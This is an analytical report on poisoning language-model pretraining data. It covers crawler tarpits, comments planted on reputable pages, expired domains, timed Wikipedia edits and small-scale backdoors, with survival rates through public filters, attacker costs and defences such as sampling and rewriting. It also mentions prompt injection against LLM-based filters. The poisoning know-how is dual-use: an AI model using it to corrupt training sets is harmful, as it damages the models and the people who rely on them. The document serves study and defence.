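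Reddit users who discuss these tools also disagree. Zhang and colleagues found 43 threads with testable claims. In 11 of them, people asserted that the output gets past training filters, and in 16 they expected the filters to remove it. The results partly support both sides. The filters removed nearly all of iocaine's output and most of Nepenthes's, but they kept almost all of Poison Fountain's code, and FineWeb kept most of the rebuilt tarpit's output.

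Zhang and colleagues did not train a model on any of this output, so their results don't show whether the text that passed the filters would harm one. The experiments with random tokens and shuffled documents suggest that crude nonsense does little harm when it makes up a small share of the training data, but neither used Markov text or subtly wrong code. The amount found in Common Crawl is also far too small to cause general damage. It would take about 89 million surviving pages to fill 1% of FineWeb, and the researchers found one. On this evidence, the sceptics are right that today's tarpits do no general harm to models trained on Common Crawl, but wrong that filters remove everything.

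Tarpits can still waste a crawler's time. Zhang and colleagues sent a crawler through an iocaine maze and through an ordinary site with the same page size and number of links per page. The crawler ran out of pages on the ordinary site after 395 requests. In the maze, it still had 5,053 addresses queued when the researchers stopped it at 1,500 requests. Some site owners only want to be left alone, and a commenter on the Hackaday article pointed out that a scraper who learns to distrust a site and drops it has done what the owner wanted.

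### What the laboratories' own crawlers collect

The greatest uncertainty is how much garbage the AI companies collect themselves. They don't publish what their crawlers fetch or keep, so Zhang and colleagues used Common Crawl instead. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) also uses Common Crawl, calling it a "reasonable proxy" for the sites that standard crawlers can reach. It may be a reasonable proxy for which sites a crawler visits, but it is a poor guide to how many pages the crawler takes from an endless site.

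*Feeding the Crawlers* (Silvers, 2026) describes a website for a fictitious company with tens of billions of possible pages and no limits on crawling. The site served about a billion requests in five months. Silvers counted about 248 million from Alibaba's Qwen crawler, 151 million from OpenAI's GPTBot, 63 million from Anthropic's ClaudeBot and 33 million from Meta's main crawler. By contrast, Common Crawl's 2022 limits would have allowed an unknown domain 1,000 addresses per crawl. Subdomains seemed to attract more traffic, and Silvers suspects that many bots treat each one as a separate site.

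GPTBot alone made more requests to this site than the number of pages needed to fill 1% of FineWeb. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the company stored those pages or trained on them. They would be easy to discard because they all belong to one registered domain. Silvers also assembles his pages from lists of prewritten text, so deduplication might match many of them. But if a company did keep such pages, a count based on Common Crawl would miss nearly all the garbage in its data.

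The companies' filters are as unknown as their crawls. Zhang and colleagues tested four public pipelines, and a private one might include a perplexity filter or run code before accepting it. Survival rates measured in August may also be out of date already, because the tools change, and Poison Fountain's developer announced 11 new versions between February and June 2026. The tools' developers ran all three sites that had output in Common Crawl, and the only independent Poison Fountain site among the eight did not appear in the archive. The study therefore contains no confirmed case of an ordinary website owner's garbage reaching a training set.

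## What if the garbage sits on pages with a good reputation?

Tarpits and poisoning services fill whole pages with garbage. An attacker can also add a little text to someone else's page, for example as a comment under an article, and benefit from that page's reputation. The domain isn't on any blocklist, other sites have linked to it for years, and the article itself passes the filters.

### A bad comment under a good article

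Most filters calculate one result for a whole page, so a short comment on a long article has little effect. If a museum's blog post has 960 words in 15 paragraphs and a comment adds 40 random letter strings, the comment makes up 4% of the words. It raises the average word length from about 4.25 letters to 4.3, well below Gopher's limit of 10. Fifteen of the 16 lines still end in punctuation, while FineWeb requires just over 12%. The fastText classifiers and perplexity filters also average over the page, so the comment hardly changes their scores.

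Fuzzy deduplication has the same weakness. Two different articles of this length that contain the same 40-word comment share 36 of about 1,960 distinct five-word shingles. That is a similarity of 0.02, so MinHash will practically never match them. Methods that look for repeated lines or passages are more likely to catch the comment, but only if the attacker posts the same wording many times.

C4's ban on obscene words has the opposite problem, because a single rude comment can remove a good article from the dataset.

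### Expired domains and timed edits

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) demonstrated two ways to exploit sources that dataset builders already trusted. One concerns image datasets such as LAION-400M, which consist of captions and links to images, so each user has to download the images separately. When a linked domain expires, anyone can buy it and serve different images at the old addresses.

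At 2023 prices, controlling 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M would have cost $60 a year. The researchers bought expired domains that appeared in ten datasets, served only error messages from them, and counted over 800 downloads they could have poisoned. They then trained a model on a private copy of LAION-400M with 1,000 images replaced for each of ten targets. For six of the ten, the model gave a chosen image the wrong label the researchers wanted. They also searched two datasets for signs that someone had already poisoned them this way, and found none.

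This attack doesn't work the same way on text from Common Crawl, because the archive stores the pages themselves. Someone who buys a domain in 2026 can't change what the crawler saved in 2019. But the new owner inherits the links that point to the domain, and probably a larger page budget in later crawls than a new domain would get.

The other attack concerns Wikipedia, which developers usually download as a complete copy, called a dump. Vandalism on Wikipedia often disappears within minutes, but an edit that is in place when the dump reaches the article stays in that dump permanently. Carlini and colleagues found that they could usually predict when the dump would reach an article to within about half an hour. Without making any edits, they compared their predictions with 18 months of editing history and estimated that an attacker could get bad edits to 6.5% of English articles into a dump.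 They expect bans and limits on editing speed to keep a real attacker well below that.

English Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, so damage to 6.5% of it would affect about one document in 23,000, a negligible amount of bulk garbage. The risk is greater in other languages. Of 35 other Wikipedias, 22 were easier to poison than the English one, and the highest estimate was 25.3%. Datasets in those languages also tend to rely more on Wikipedia.

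### Which integrity checks developers have adopted

A dataset builder can prevent the image attack by publishing a hash of every image for users to compare with what they download. By May 2024, six of the datasets provided such hashes: CC3M, CC12M and four LAION datasets. Carlini and colleagues also added an optional check to img2dataset, the download program behind about three quarters of the requests to their domains.

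The hash check discards a lot of data. Of 3.3 million images in CC3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Websites often resize or re-encode images for harmless reasons, which changes the hash just as an attack would. According to Carlini and colleagues, LAION-400M's builders made the hashes optional because many users would rather have an accurate model than a secure one. Three datasets published after the paper first appeared had no hashes.

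For Wikipedia, the researchers proposed visiting articles in random order over 24 hours, which they calculate would protect 89.5% of articles from a randomly timed edit. Another option is to hold each dump for a day and apply corrections from trusted editors before releasing it. Editors would catch 90% of bad edits within a day, compared with 50% within five minutes. Researchers at Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, acknowledged the problem, but the paper reports no change to the dumps.

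Neither approach transfers easily to a general web crawl, because there is no trusted earlier version of the web to compare pages with and nobody reviews changes to all of it. Carlini and colleagues suggest trusting content only if it appears on many sites, but for text that would mean discarding most of what makes individual pages useful.

### From the comment box to the training set

Wikipedia and expired domains make up only a small part of the web, while comment sections appear on all kinds of sites. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues estimated the chance that text posted in comment sections ends up in a training set.

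They scanned 181,857 pages from a December 2025 Common Crawl snapshot and found comments on 3.4% of them. To avoid harming real websites, they worked on saved copies, replacing existing comments with short questions and answers that averaged 37.5 words. Then they ran the pages through the Resiliparse text extractor and filters from Dolma 3, including its quality classifier with a separate cut-off for each topic.

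| Stage | Share that passes | Share of all sampled pages left, by calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| Comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 2.4% |
| Page passes the text rules | 28.8% | 0.70% |
| Page passes the English filters | 40.4% | 0.28% |
| Page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% | 0.13% |

Multiplying the five shares gives 0.13%, although the figure in the paper's introduction is 0.15%. Deduplicating whole documents made no difference, as one would expect from the low similarity between pages with the same comment.

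The researchers point out that 0.13% is more than Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3. The 0.13% figure assumes a comment on every page that has a comment section. In a crawl the size of August 2026's, that would mean about 73 million comments, of which about 2.9 million would reach the dataset.

Souly and colleagues needed 250 documents for a backdoor. At the same rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get that many comments through. If the attacker tried only pages with a comment section, the remaining shares multiply to 3.9%, so 250 survivors would take about 6,300 comments. But Souly and colleagues' documents averaged 1,680 tokens, and these comments would have about 50. It is unknown whether 250 texts that short would be enough.

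Other parts of the estimate probably overstate what an attacker could do. It starts with pages that Common Crawl has already fetched, whereas someone posting a comment today doesn't know whether the crawler will return. It also counts every page with comments as open to attack, even if the site requires an account, has moderators or runs a spam filter. An appendix suggests that only about 23% of pages with comments let people post without an account, which would lower the estimate from 0.13% to 0.03%. The 23% figure is uncertain because the appendix lists 372,883 pages with comments, twice the total number of pages the researchers scanned according to the main text.

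Advertising turned out to be an ineffective way for an attacker to get text into a crawl. Graf and colleagues examined over a million advertising slots in Common Crawl pages and found no text adverts. Most slots were empty because the adverts load only when a browser runs the page's scripts. When they loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser, most adverts appeared in separate frames whose text isn't part of the page, and none of the text in the page itself came from an advertiser.

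### What decides whether a comment survives

After extraction, 5.5% of pages with planted comments passed the filters, compared with 7.2% of the same kind of pages with their original comments. Graf and colleagues do not consider the difference significant. Much of the loss in both cases was unrelated to comments. For example, the English filters removed about 60% of the remaining pages, presumably because most were in other languages.

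The researchers also tested whether better-written comments were more likely to survive the pipeline. They had GPT-4.1, a language model from OpenAI, write comments for a given purpose, such as spreading a false scientific claim or confusing a future model about who made it. They ran each comment through the pipeline, told GPT-4.1 which ones had survived, and had it try again. Several rounds did not significantly raise the survival rate.

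Both results suggest that the host page matters more than the comment. One successful comment claimed that gravity doesn't exist in Australia. The quality classifier gave its page a score of only 0.003, but that was still above the cut-off for pages about education and jobs, which was 0.00001.

The repeated attempts are weaker evidence than the comparison with ordinary comments, because GPT-4.1's first versions may already have been about as acceptable as a comment can be. The tests also used only fluent comments. Random letters would probably do nearly as well on a long page, for the reasons in the museum example, but they could change the result on a page with only two paragraphs of its own.

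Sitting on a reputable page protects garbage from filters less than one might expect. The 3.9% survival rate for comments is roughly similar to the 5.6% to 6.7% of Nepenthes pages that survived FineWeb in Zhang and colleagues' tests, although the pipelines differ. Strict filters remove most ordinary pages too, and the comments on those pages are removed with them. The attacker mainly gains access to the crawl without having to register domains or get other sites to link to them.

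### Fifty tokens at a time

A surviving comment adds very little text. Graf and colleagues don't report the length of the host pages, so the figures here are calculated for an assumed length of 1,000 words. A 37.5-word comment makes up 3.75% of such a page. If an attacker has commented on every page with comments, and those pages pass the filters as often as other pages, about 2.4% of the documents in the finished dataset contain a planted comment, and the planted comments make up 0.09% of the text.

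Filling 1% of FineWeb would take three billion surviving comments of 50 tokens, compared with 89 million surviving pages of the length used earlier. At a survival rate of 3.9%, the attacker would have to post about 76 billion comments. In a single crawl, that is roughly a thousand on every page with comments. The comments would then contain far more text than the articles, so the filters would be scoring mostly garbage. Comments are therefore a poor way to make a model worse overall.

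They are better suited to spreading a particular claim. Graf and colleagues trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text from Dolma 3 and added short passages that favoured one company over a competitor, such as Citroën over Renault. They measured how often each model gave a higher probability to a sentence favouring that company than to the same sentence with the names swapped. The table shows the results for the largest model, averaged over three pairs of companies.

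| Planted share of training tokens | After pretraining | After further training as a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% | 51.3% |
| 0.001% | 63.7% | 53.6% |
| 0.01% | 71.2% | 54.6% |
| 0.1% | 71.5% | 54.0% |

Even the smallest share of these passages clearly shifted the model's preference. Before the researchers trained the models to follow instructions, the passages worked about equally well whether they looked like a chat transcript, a labelled question and answer, or ordinary prose. That training removed most of the shift, and more of it in larger models. At the highest share, the smallest model kept about 40% of the shift and the largest about 14%. The largest model kept no measurable shift from passages in ordinary prose.

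For a dataset of 15 trillion tokens, 0.001% is 150 million tokens, or three million surviving comments. An attacker would have to post about 76 million comments for that many to survive, or roughly one on every page with comments in a monthly crawl. The task would be much easier if the number of planted passages mattered more than their share of the dataset, as it did for Souly and colleagues' backdoors.

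Graf and colleagues' results give some support to this if one converts the shares into tokens. They trained each model on about 40 tokens per parameter, so the 65-million-parameter model with a share of 0.01% received about 260,000 planted tokens, and the 709-million-parameter model with a share of 0.001% received about 284,000. Their preferences shifted by 9.5 and 11.1 points, although the larger model's share was ten times smaller. Other pairs of models match less closely. At about half a million planted tokens, for instance, the 1.3-billion-parameter model shifted by 11.2 points, while a 150-million-parameter model with slightly more planted text shifted by 16.0.

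If the number of comments is what counts, about 5,700 surviving comments could noticeably shift a model before chatbot training. But the models tested were small, and the researchers used only 40 different passages per pair of companies, repeated many times. They also chose comparisons on which the clean models had almost no preference. A claim that contradicts most of the web, such as the one about gravity, would probably be harder to establish.

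### Rewriting the web removes noise and keeps claims

Some developers use a language model to rephrase web pages, then train on the new version. Graf and colleagues tested what this does to planted text. They added four kinds of comment, each to at least 257 pages that had already passed the filters. They then had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, paraphrase every paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

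| Planted text | Still present after rewriting |
|---|---|
| 256 random characters after a trigger | 1.2% of pages |
| A question repeated word for word after a trigger | 1.0% |
| Trigger for ignoring safety rules | 6.7% |
| Harmful answer accompanying that trigger | 70.0% |
| False or one-sided claim that one company is better | 65.3% |

Rewriting therefore works well against random characters, which have no meaning for a paraphrase to preserve. It works less well against claims in normal prose, because the rewriting model mostly kept their meaning. It weakens backdoors more than the table might suggest, because a harmful answer without its trigger can no longer teach a model to react to that trigger.

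The test did not include Markov text. A rewriting model might leave it out, or might turn it into smooth sentences that mean just as little. That would make matters worse, because the perplexity filter that recognises Markov text would have trouble detecting the smooth version. Rewriting also takes much more compute than scoring, since a language model has to generate the whole text.

### Treating comments differently from articles

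The most direct remedy is to separate comments from the main text before any filter runs. Common extraction programs can do part of this. According to its documentation, Resiliparse's *HTML2Text* has a setting that controls whether comment sections count as main content, and developers can also name page elements to skip. Trafilatura has an option to leave out comments below articles.

The choice of extractor also affects which pages survive the later steps. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (2026) describes running DCLM-Baseline's pipeline on text from three extractors. Of all the pages kept, 61% were kept with only one extractor. Graf and colleagues' survival rates come from Resiliparse and Dolma 3's filters, so the rates for FineWeb, which uses Trafilatura, may be quite different.

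Dropping all comments would be simple but wasteful, because on forums and question-and-answer sites, users' posts are the content. DCLM even used popular Reddit answers as examples of good text. Graf and colleagues suggest filtering comments separately instead. The existing rules would then need new thresholds, since Gopher's minimum of 50 words would remove the average planted comment along with most genuine ones. Another option would be to judge text line by line, as Henriksson and colleagues proposed.

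Another proposal is to give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. Zhang and colleagues also recommend checking where text comes from. Reducing the weight of whole pages would mainly hurt small blogs, whose owners often allow open comments and whose articles are no worse for it, so reducing the weight of only the comments would do much less harm.

Developers could also compare snapshots and treat pages with new comments as riskier. By itself, this would flag every active discussion, and it can't help with a page that Common Crawl has fetched only once. Looking for similar comments that appear on many unrelated sites between two crawls would be more informative, but Graf and colleagues note that a language model can easily word the comment differently for each site.

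Website owners can stop some of these comments before a crawler reaches them by requiring accounts, limiting how fast people can post, or using moderation tools that flag repetitive comments. The blogging software WordPress runs on 85.2% of the pages with comments that Graf and colleagues list, so a change to WordPress would reach most of the affected sites. In their test installation, WordPress's default settings allowed automated comments without an account.

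## How does an attacker who knows the pipeline adapt, and what does it cost?

Someone who wants garbage to pass a filter has to change it, and some changes cost more than others. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, a study of how spammers and others evade classifiers, treated this as a sum:

cost = Σ a_i · |x_i − x′_i|

Here x′ is the version the attacker would most like to send, and x is the version they send. Each x_i is a feature, such as a word's count, and a_i is the cost of changing it by one unit. A spammer has to keep the advert in the message, so a_i is high for the advert's words. Bulk garbage has no message to keep, so a_i is close to zero for most features.

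### What each filter requires

| Filter | What garbage needs in order to pass | What that costs |
|---|---|---|
| Crawl limits and blocklists | Many unlisted domains, or space on other people's pages | Registration fees, and the work of getting links |
| Text extraction | A body of text in the page's HTML | Almost nothing |
| Language identification | Real words in the right language | A source text |
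| Text rules | Normal length, punctuation and layout | A one-off change to the generator |
| Deduplication | New wording on every page | A little computing time |
| Perplexity, 5-gram model | Plausible short phrases | Almost nothing |
| Perplexity, neural model | Sentences that follow from one another | A language model, or real text to alter |
| fastText quality classifier | Vocabulary of the approved kind | A suitable source text |
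| Transformer quality classifier | Approved style, and probably some coherence | Probably a language model |

A Markov generator trained on good prose already meets most of these conditions and even produces varied vocabulary. Zhang and colleagues measured vocabulary diversity in several samples. Nepenthes text scored 135 or 187, depending on its source, while FineWeb scored 91. A filter that required more varied vocabulary would therefore remove real pages first.

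Only a few people have to do any work to adapt. Poison Fountain is a central service, so a new version reaches every participating website without any effort from the site's owner.

### Where the garbage stops being crude

Word-by-word imitation fails against the neural perplexity filter, which let through only about 1% of Nepenthes pages. To get more pages through, an attacker needs sentences that make sense together, which a language model can write. At the prices assumed in the next table, a token from a small language model costs about 900 times as much as a token of Markov text.

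Fluent text that makes sense and is true, like the text in Cloudflare's maze, does a model no harm. An attacker using fluent text therefore has to make it wrong to do damage, and these filters don't check whether a page is accurate.

Altering genuine pages can take less work than writing new ones. Hackaday's *ShieldFont* describes a tool that replaces about a quarter of the words in a page's HTML, so that the text stays grammatical but becomes nonsense. A special font displays the original words on screen. Crawlers that read only the HTML get garbage from a site with an established reputation. The text rules would probably accept it, but a neural perplexity filter might flag it because so many words don't fit.

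The corrupted text also harms some of the site's own readers, because screen readers and search engines get the wrong words too. A commenter with poor eyesight complained that their browser settings would show them the corrupted version. Scrapers can recover the real text by processing the page as displayed, but this makes scraping much more expensive.

### How much garbage would it take?

The number of tokens crawlers would have to collect is 150 billion, which is 1% of FineWeb, divided by the survival rate. The table uses the survival rates of the rebuilt tarpit pages without and with final punctuation. Pages here have 1,000 tokens, fewer than the 1,680 in the earlier estimates.

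The cost estimates assume round prices of $0.04 per core-hour for a generator that writes 100,000 tokens per second, $0.10 per gigabyte sent, $2 per domain, and $0.10 per million tokens from a small language model. They also assume that each page is ten kilobytes and that each domain supplies 1,000 pages per crawl, which was the limit for an unknown domain in 2022.

| To fill 1% of FineWeb | 16.4% survive | 91.9% survive |
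|---|---|---|
| Tokens crawled | 915 billion | 163 billion |
| Pages crawled | 915 million | 163 million |
| Compared with a snapshot of two billion pages | 46% | 8% |
| Generating Markov text | $100 | $20 |
| Sending the pages | $900 | $160 |
| Domains, if one crawl collects everything | $1.8 million | $330,000 |
| Domains, if twelve crawls share the work | $150,000 | $27,000 |
| Language model text instead of Markov text | $92,000 | $16,000 |

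A rented server might add several hundred dollars a year. The domains cost at least 150 times as much as writing and sending the garbage. The table also leaves out getting links from sites that Common Crawl already crawls, which is probably the hardest part. Using a language model would add less to the total than the domains do, so the price of fluent text is not much of a barrier.

The amounts found so far are far below the lower figure in the table, 163 million pages. Zhang and colleagues found 4,917 distinct documents of tool output in Common Crawl, including those from iocaine's two sites, which is about 1/33,000 of that figure. DFRLab found about 40,000 Pravda articles, or about 1/4,000 of it.

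Real tarpit pages are also short. FineWeb's extractor recovered a median of 692 characters, or roughly 160 tokens, from Nepenthes pages made from web text. At that length and a survival rate of 6.7%, an attacker would need about 14 billion pages to fill 1% of FineWeb, as many as in seven whole snapshots.

Adding 150 billion tokens of garbage to a single crawl would be easy to notice. FineWeb's 96 snapshots contribute an average of 156 billion tokens each, so the garbage would almost double what that crawl supplies. Spread over twelve crawls, it would add 8% to each, which a developer could mistake for ordinary variation.

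Developers who train mostly on the newest crawl are more exposed. One percent of an average snapshot's contribution is about 1.6 billion tokens. At a 91.9% survival rate, an attacker could supply that many in a single crawl with 1,700 domains, which would cost $3,400 to register.

Bulk garbage is a poor choice for an attacker who can adapt. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor with 420,000 tokens, whereas filling 1% of FineWeb would take about 350,000 times as many.

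### The comparison with email spam

Email spammers have also had to get past filters. Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), tested what happens when spammers add words typical of legitimate mail. They trained two filters on 500,000 messages labelled by Hotmail users. Like fastText, both filters give each feature a weight and compare the total with a threshold. The table shows how many added words it took to get half of the blocked spam through.

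| How the spammer chooses the words | Test messages needed | Naive Bayes filter | Maximum entropy filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random from a dictionary | None | Never works | Never works |
| Common English words | None | 898 | 845 |
| Words much more common in ordinary English than in spam | None | 112 | 149 |
| Quick search using the filter's decisions | 3,083 or 4,262 | 59 | 20 |
| Thorough search using the filter's decisions | 61,982 or 68,987 | 29 | 9 |

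The second and third rows give the best result from four collections of English text. Random words made messages look more like spam, probably because so many spammers were already adding them. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) cites the study as evidence that adding random or common words does not work against a naive Bayes filter. That is fair for the first two methods, but the third, which also needs no feedback, takes only 112 words.

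Attacks using lists of 1,000 good words cut the amount of spam the filters blocked by between 63% and almost 100%. Lowd and Meek then retrained the filters with 5,000 additional messages, in which the spam contained these words, and gave those messages extra weight. The retrained filters blocked about as much spam as they had before the attacks. But the experiment covered only one round, with the same word lists before and after retraining. Lowd and Meek could only "assume (and hope!)" that developers can retrain filters faster than spammers can find new words.

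Mail providers also use the sender's reputation, so they can block a server with a history of sending spam regardless of what its next message contains. The closest equivalents for web pages are domain blocklists and crawl budgets based on links.

The comparison with email spam fails mainly because attackers get little feedback from a private pipeline. A spammer can open an account, send test messages to it and see which ones arrive. An attacker who publishes garbage can check Common Crawl's public index to see whether the crawler took a page, but no public record shows whether a company's filters kept it. The attacker might have to wait months for a finished model to get any further evidence, and a small share of garbage would hardly change the model's behaviour.

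Retraining would also be less effective against bulk garbage than against spam. A spam message with a hundred good words still contains an advert the filter can recognise, but a word-based filter can't learn to reject Markov text without also rejecting genuine pages like the ones it was generated from. Virus Bulletin describes a similar effect in a poisoned mail filter, which became more likely to treat legitimate messages as spam.

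Dataset builders have some advantages over email providers. They can discard more data. Lowd and Meek let their filters block 10% of legitimate mail and admitted this might sound excessive, whereas FineWeb-Edu drops about 90% of FineWeb. Builders also have time to refilter an old crawl with better tools. But they don't have millions of users reporting bad pages, and if they discover garbage after training a model, fixing the filter won't remove the garbage's effects from that model.

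### Does secrecy help?

Projects such as Olmo, DCLM and FineWeb publish their sources and tools, so an attacker can run the filters privately as often as they like and get more feedback than a spammer would. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* warns that attackers could use this feedback to refine their text, but says nobody has yet established how much they would gain. In the study's test, repeated attempts with feedback did not significantly improve the text's survival.

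Secret thresholds alone give little protection, because text with normal word lengths and punctuation passes almost any sensible one.

Keeping the kinds of filter secret is more useful. The rebuilt tarpit pages that survived FineWeb 91.9% of the time never survived DCLM-Baseline. A version with shorter paragraphs survived DCLM-Baseline 4.4% of the time but FineWeb only 0.3%. An attacker who did not know which pipeline a company used could publish equal numbers of both versions. About 46% of all the pages would then survive FineWeb, or 2.2% would survive DCLM-Baseline, so the attacker would need only about twice as much garbage as one who knew the pipeline.

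The blog post *I'm worried about adversarial training data* suggests adding randomness to cleaning and training, which makes individual decisions harder to predict. But Lowd and Meek point out that if a mail filter gives wrong answers at a fixed rate, spammers can send more test messages and average out the errors. Randomness matters even less to someone spreading bulk garbage, who needs a good average survival rate and doesn't care which pages get through.

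Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes. Zhang and colleagues could find the Nepenthes page in FineWeb only because the dataset is public.

### Combining filters and reading samples

Applying different kinds of filters in sequence is a stronger defence than keeping one filter secret. Keeping only pages that pass both the FineWeb and DCLM-Baseline filters would leave no pages in the first tarpit format and at most 0.3% of those in the second. But it would also leave at most 1.2% of FineWeb's own documents and at most 0.2% of genuine technical documentation. A neural perplexity filter would probably be a better addition, because it tests something that the text rules and fastText classifiers miss.

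Language models can also act as filters, but *I'm worried about adversarial training data* points out that a page can contain instructions aimed at the model that reads it. The post suggests having several different models vote, so the same trick is less likely to work on all of them. It adds that AI companies seemed to treat filtering as a way to remove low-quality data, not data from an adversary.

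Reading random samples works well against bulk garbage because the attack depends on volume. If garbage makes up a share q of the pages, the probability of finding at least one garbage page in a random sample of n pages is

1 − (1 − q)^n

If 1% of the pages are garbage, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one garbage page. Reading the sample at one minute per page takes five hours. Once readers find a garbage page, developers can remove everything from its domain and look for related domains.

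Sampling is less practical when the garbage is rare or concentrated in one small language. At a minute a page, reading 300 pages for each of FineWeb2's 1,868 combinations of language and script would take more than 9,000 hours. Fluent falsehoods take longer than a minute to check. Readers can recognise Markov text at a glance, but they may need to look up facts or run code to find an error in Poison Fountain's output.

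Zhang and colleagues suggest using online discussions as another warning sign, but this would have missed iocaine's two sites, which supplied 88.5% of the captured documents.

Rewriting pages with a language model removes random characters but keeps most fluent claims. At the assumed price of $0.10 per million tokens, rewriting 15 trillion tokens would cost $1.5 million. By comparison, an attacker could generate enough fluent text to fill 1% of FineWeb for $16,000 at the higher survival rate.

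Developers can also make their existing filters stricter, but this may make the model worse. Leo Gao's *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021) reports that aggressive filtering lowered a language model's performance on a wide range of tasks. Gao suspects that the filter's score is a rough substitute for quality, and that selecting too strongly for it favours pages that score well without being good. An attacker who knows the classifier would try to produce such pages.

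### Could a large model do without filters?

Mohri and colleagues question whether developers need filters. They trained models of different sizes for different lengths of time on a 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl and on five filtered versions of it. They then measured how well each model predicted three other collections of text.

The unfiltered sample gave the worst results when computing power was limited, but the best when there was enough of it and the model had at least 330 million parameters. A model with 15 million parameters showed no sign of catching up when trained on the unfiltered sample. The filtered versions were smaller, so a large model ran out of new text sooner, while the unfiltered sample still had useful text mixed in with the junk.

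The larger the sample, the more training it takes before unfiltered text gives better results than filtered text. A model with one billion parameters did better on unfiltered text than on text filtered with RefinedWeb's rules after about one pass over the 670-million-token sample. This took about three passes with two billion tokens, and ten with ten billion.

From such results, Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on all 240 trillion tokens in their pool would become the better choice at around 10^30 arithmetic operations. They put the largest current training runs at about 5 × 10^26, 2,000 times less, and cite a forecast of 10^29 by 2030. Their estimate could be far off, because it extrapolates from at most ten billion tokens to a pool 24,000 times as large.

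Filtering still helps with ordinary amounts of computing power. In *TBDFiltering* (2026), researchers trained Gemma 3 models of several sizes on 172 billion tokens from three web datasets. Models trained on filtered text did significantly better on eight common tasks than models trained on a random selection. Mohri and colleagues also expect filtering to remain important when computing power is limited.

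### Does this hold for deliberate garbage?

Mohri and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation of why large models can tolerate junk. They consider a simple linear model that has to learn several tasks whose inputs never overlap. The model can learn every task without interference if it has enough capacity, but otherwise it loses some accuracy. Junk behaves like an extra task that a large model can learn separately.

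The explanation depends on the model recognising junk from the preceding text. A model can recognise random letters after a word or two. Shuffled text is harder to recognise, and at the start of a document there is no preceding text to use. Models trained with added shuffled documents predicted text better on average, but they lost this advantage on the first token of a document.

Markov text is probably harder to recognise than shuffled text, because each short phrase looks normal, but Mohri and colleagues did not test it. Their experiments also provide little evidence about identical copies, because a page with 10,000 copies in the full pool would have only about a 3% chance of appearing in a random sample of 670 million tokens.

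Fluent falsehoods differ from garbage because they can follow exactly the same words as the truth. Mohri and colleagues expect a model to learn that Copenhagen is the capital of France if that claim appears often in its training data. Pages containing such falsehoods seem to be rare at present. When Mohri and colleagues searched part of Common Crawl for text related to astronomy questions, they found an average of 2.03 documents supporting the right answer and 0.14 contradicting it. An attacker could change that balance most easily for obscure facts, which few pages mention.

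They also give a formula for when a filter helps. Suppose a share P of the relevant training examples give the right answer, and R is the share of wrong examples that the filter keeps, divided by the share of right ones it keeps. The improvement in the model's prediction is

−log(P + (1 − P) · R)

The result is positive only when R is less than 1, which means the filter keeps a smaller share of the wrong examples than of the right ones. If P is 90% and R is 0.5, filtering raises the share of right examples to about 95%.

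Zhang and colleagues' checks of Poison Fountain's output give a rough estimate of R. FineWeb's pipeline kept 23 of 110 texts with errors and four of 48 without, which gives an R of 2.5. At that value, a starting share of 90% correct answers would fall to 78%. For code, the defect rates before and after StarCoder2's pipeline give an R of about 0.94, which would leave the share almost unchanged. The text sample is too small to show that FineWeb's pipeline keeps texts with errors at a higher rate, and the samples cover many subjects, while the formula applies to answers to one question. But neither result suggests that removing these filters would leave a model much more exposed to fluent falsehoods.

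Removing the filters could even reduce the share of well-made garbage, because much more ordinary text would remain. An attacker would need 2.4 trillion tokens to fill 1% of an unfiltered 240-trillion-token pool, about 15 times the 163 billion needed to fill 1% of FineWeb if 91.9% of them survived.
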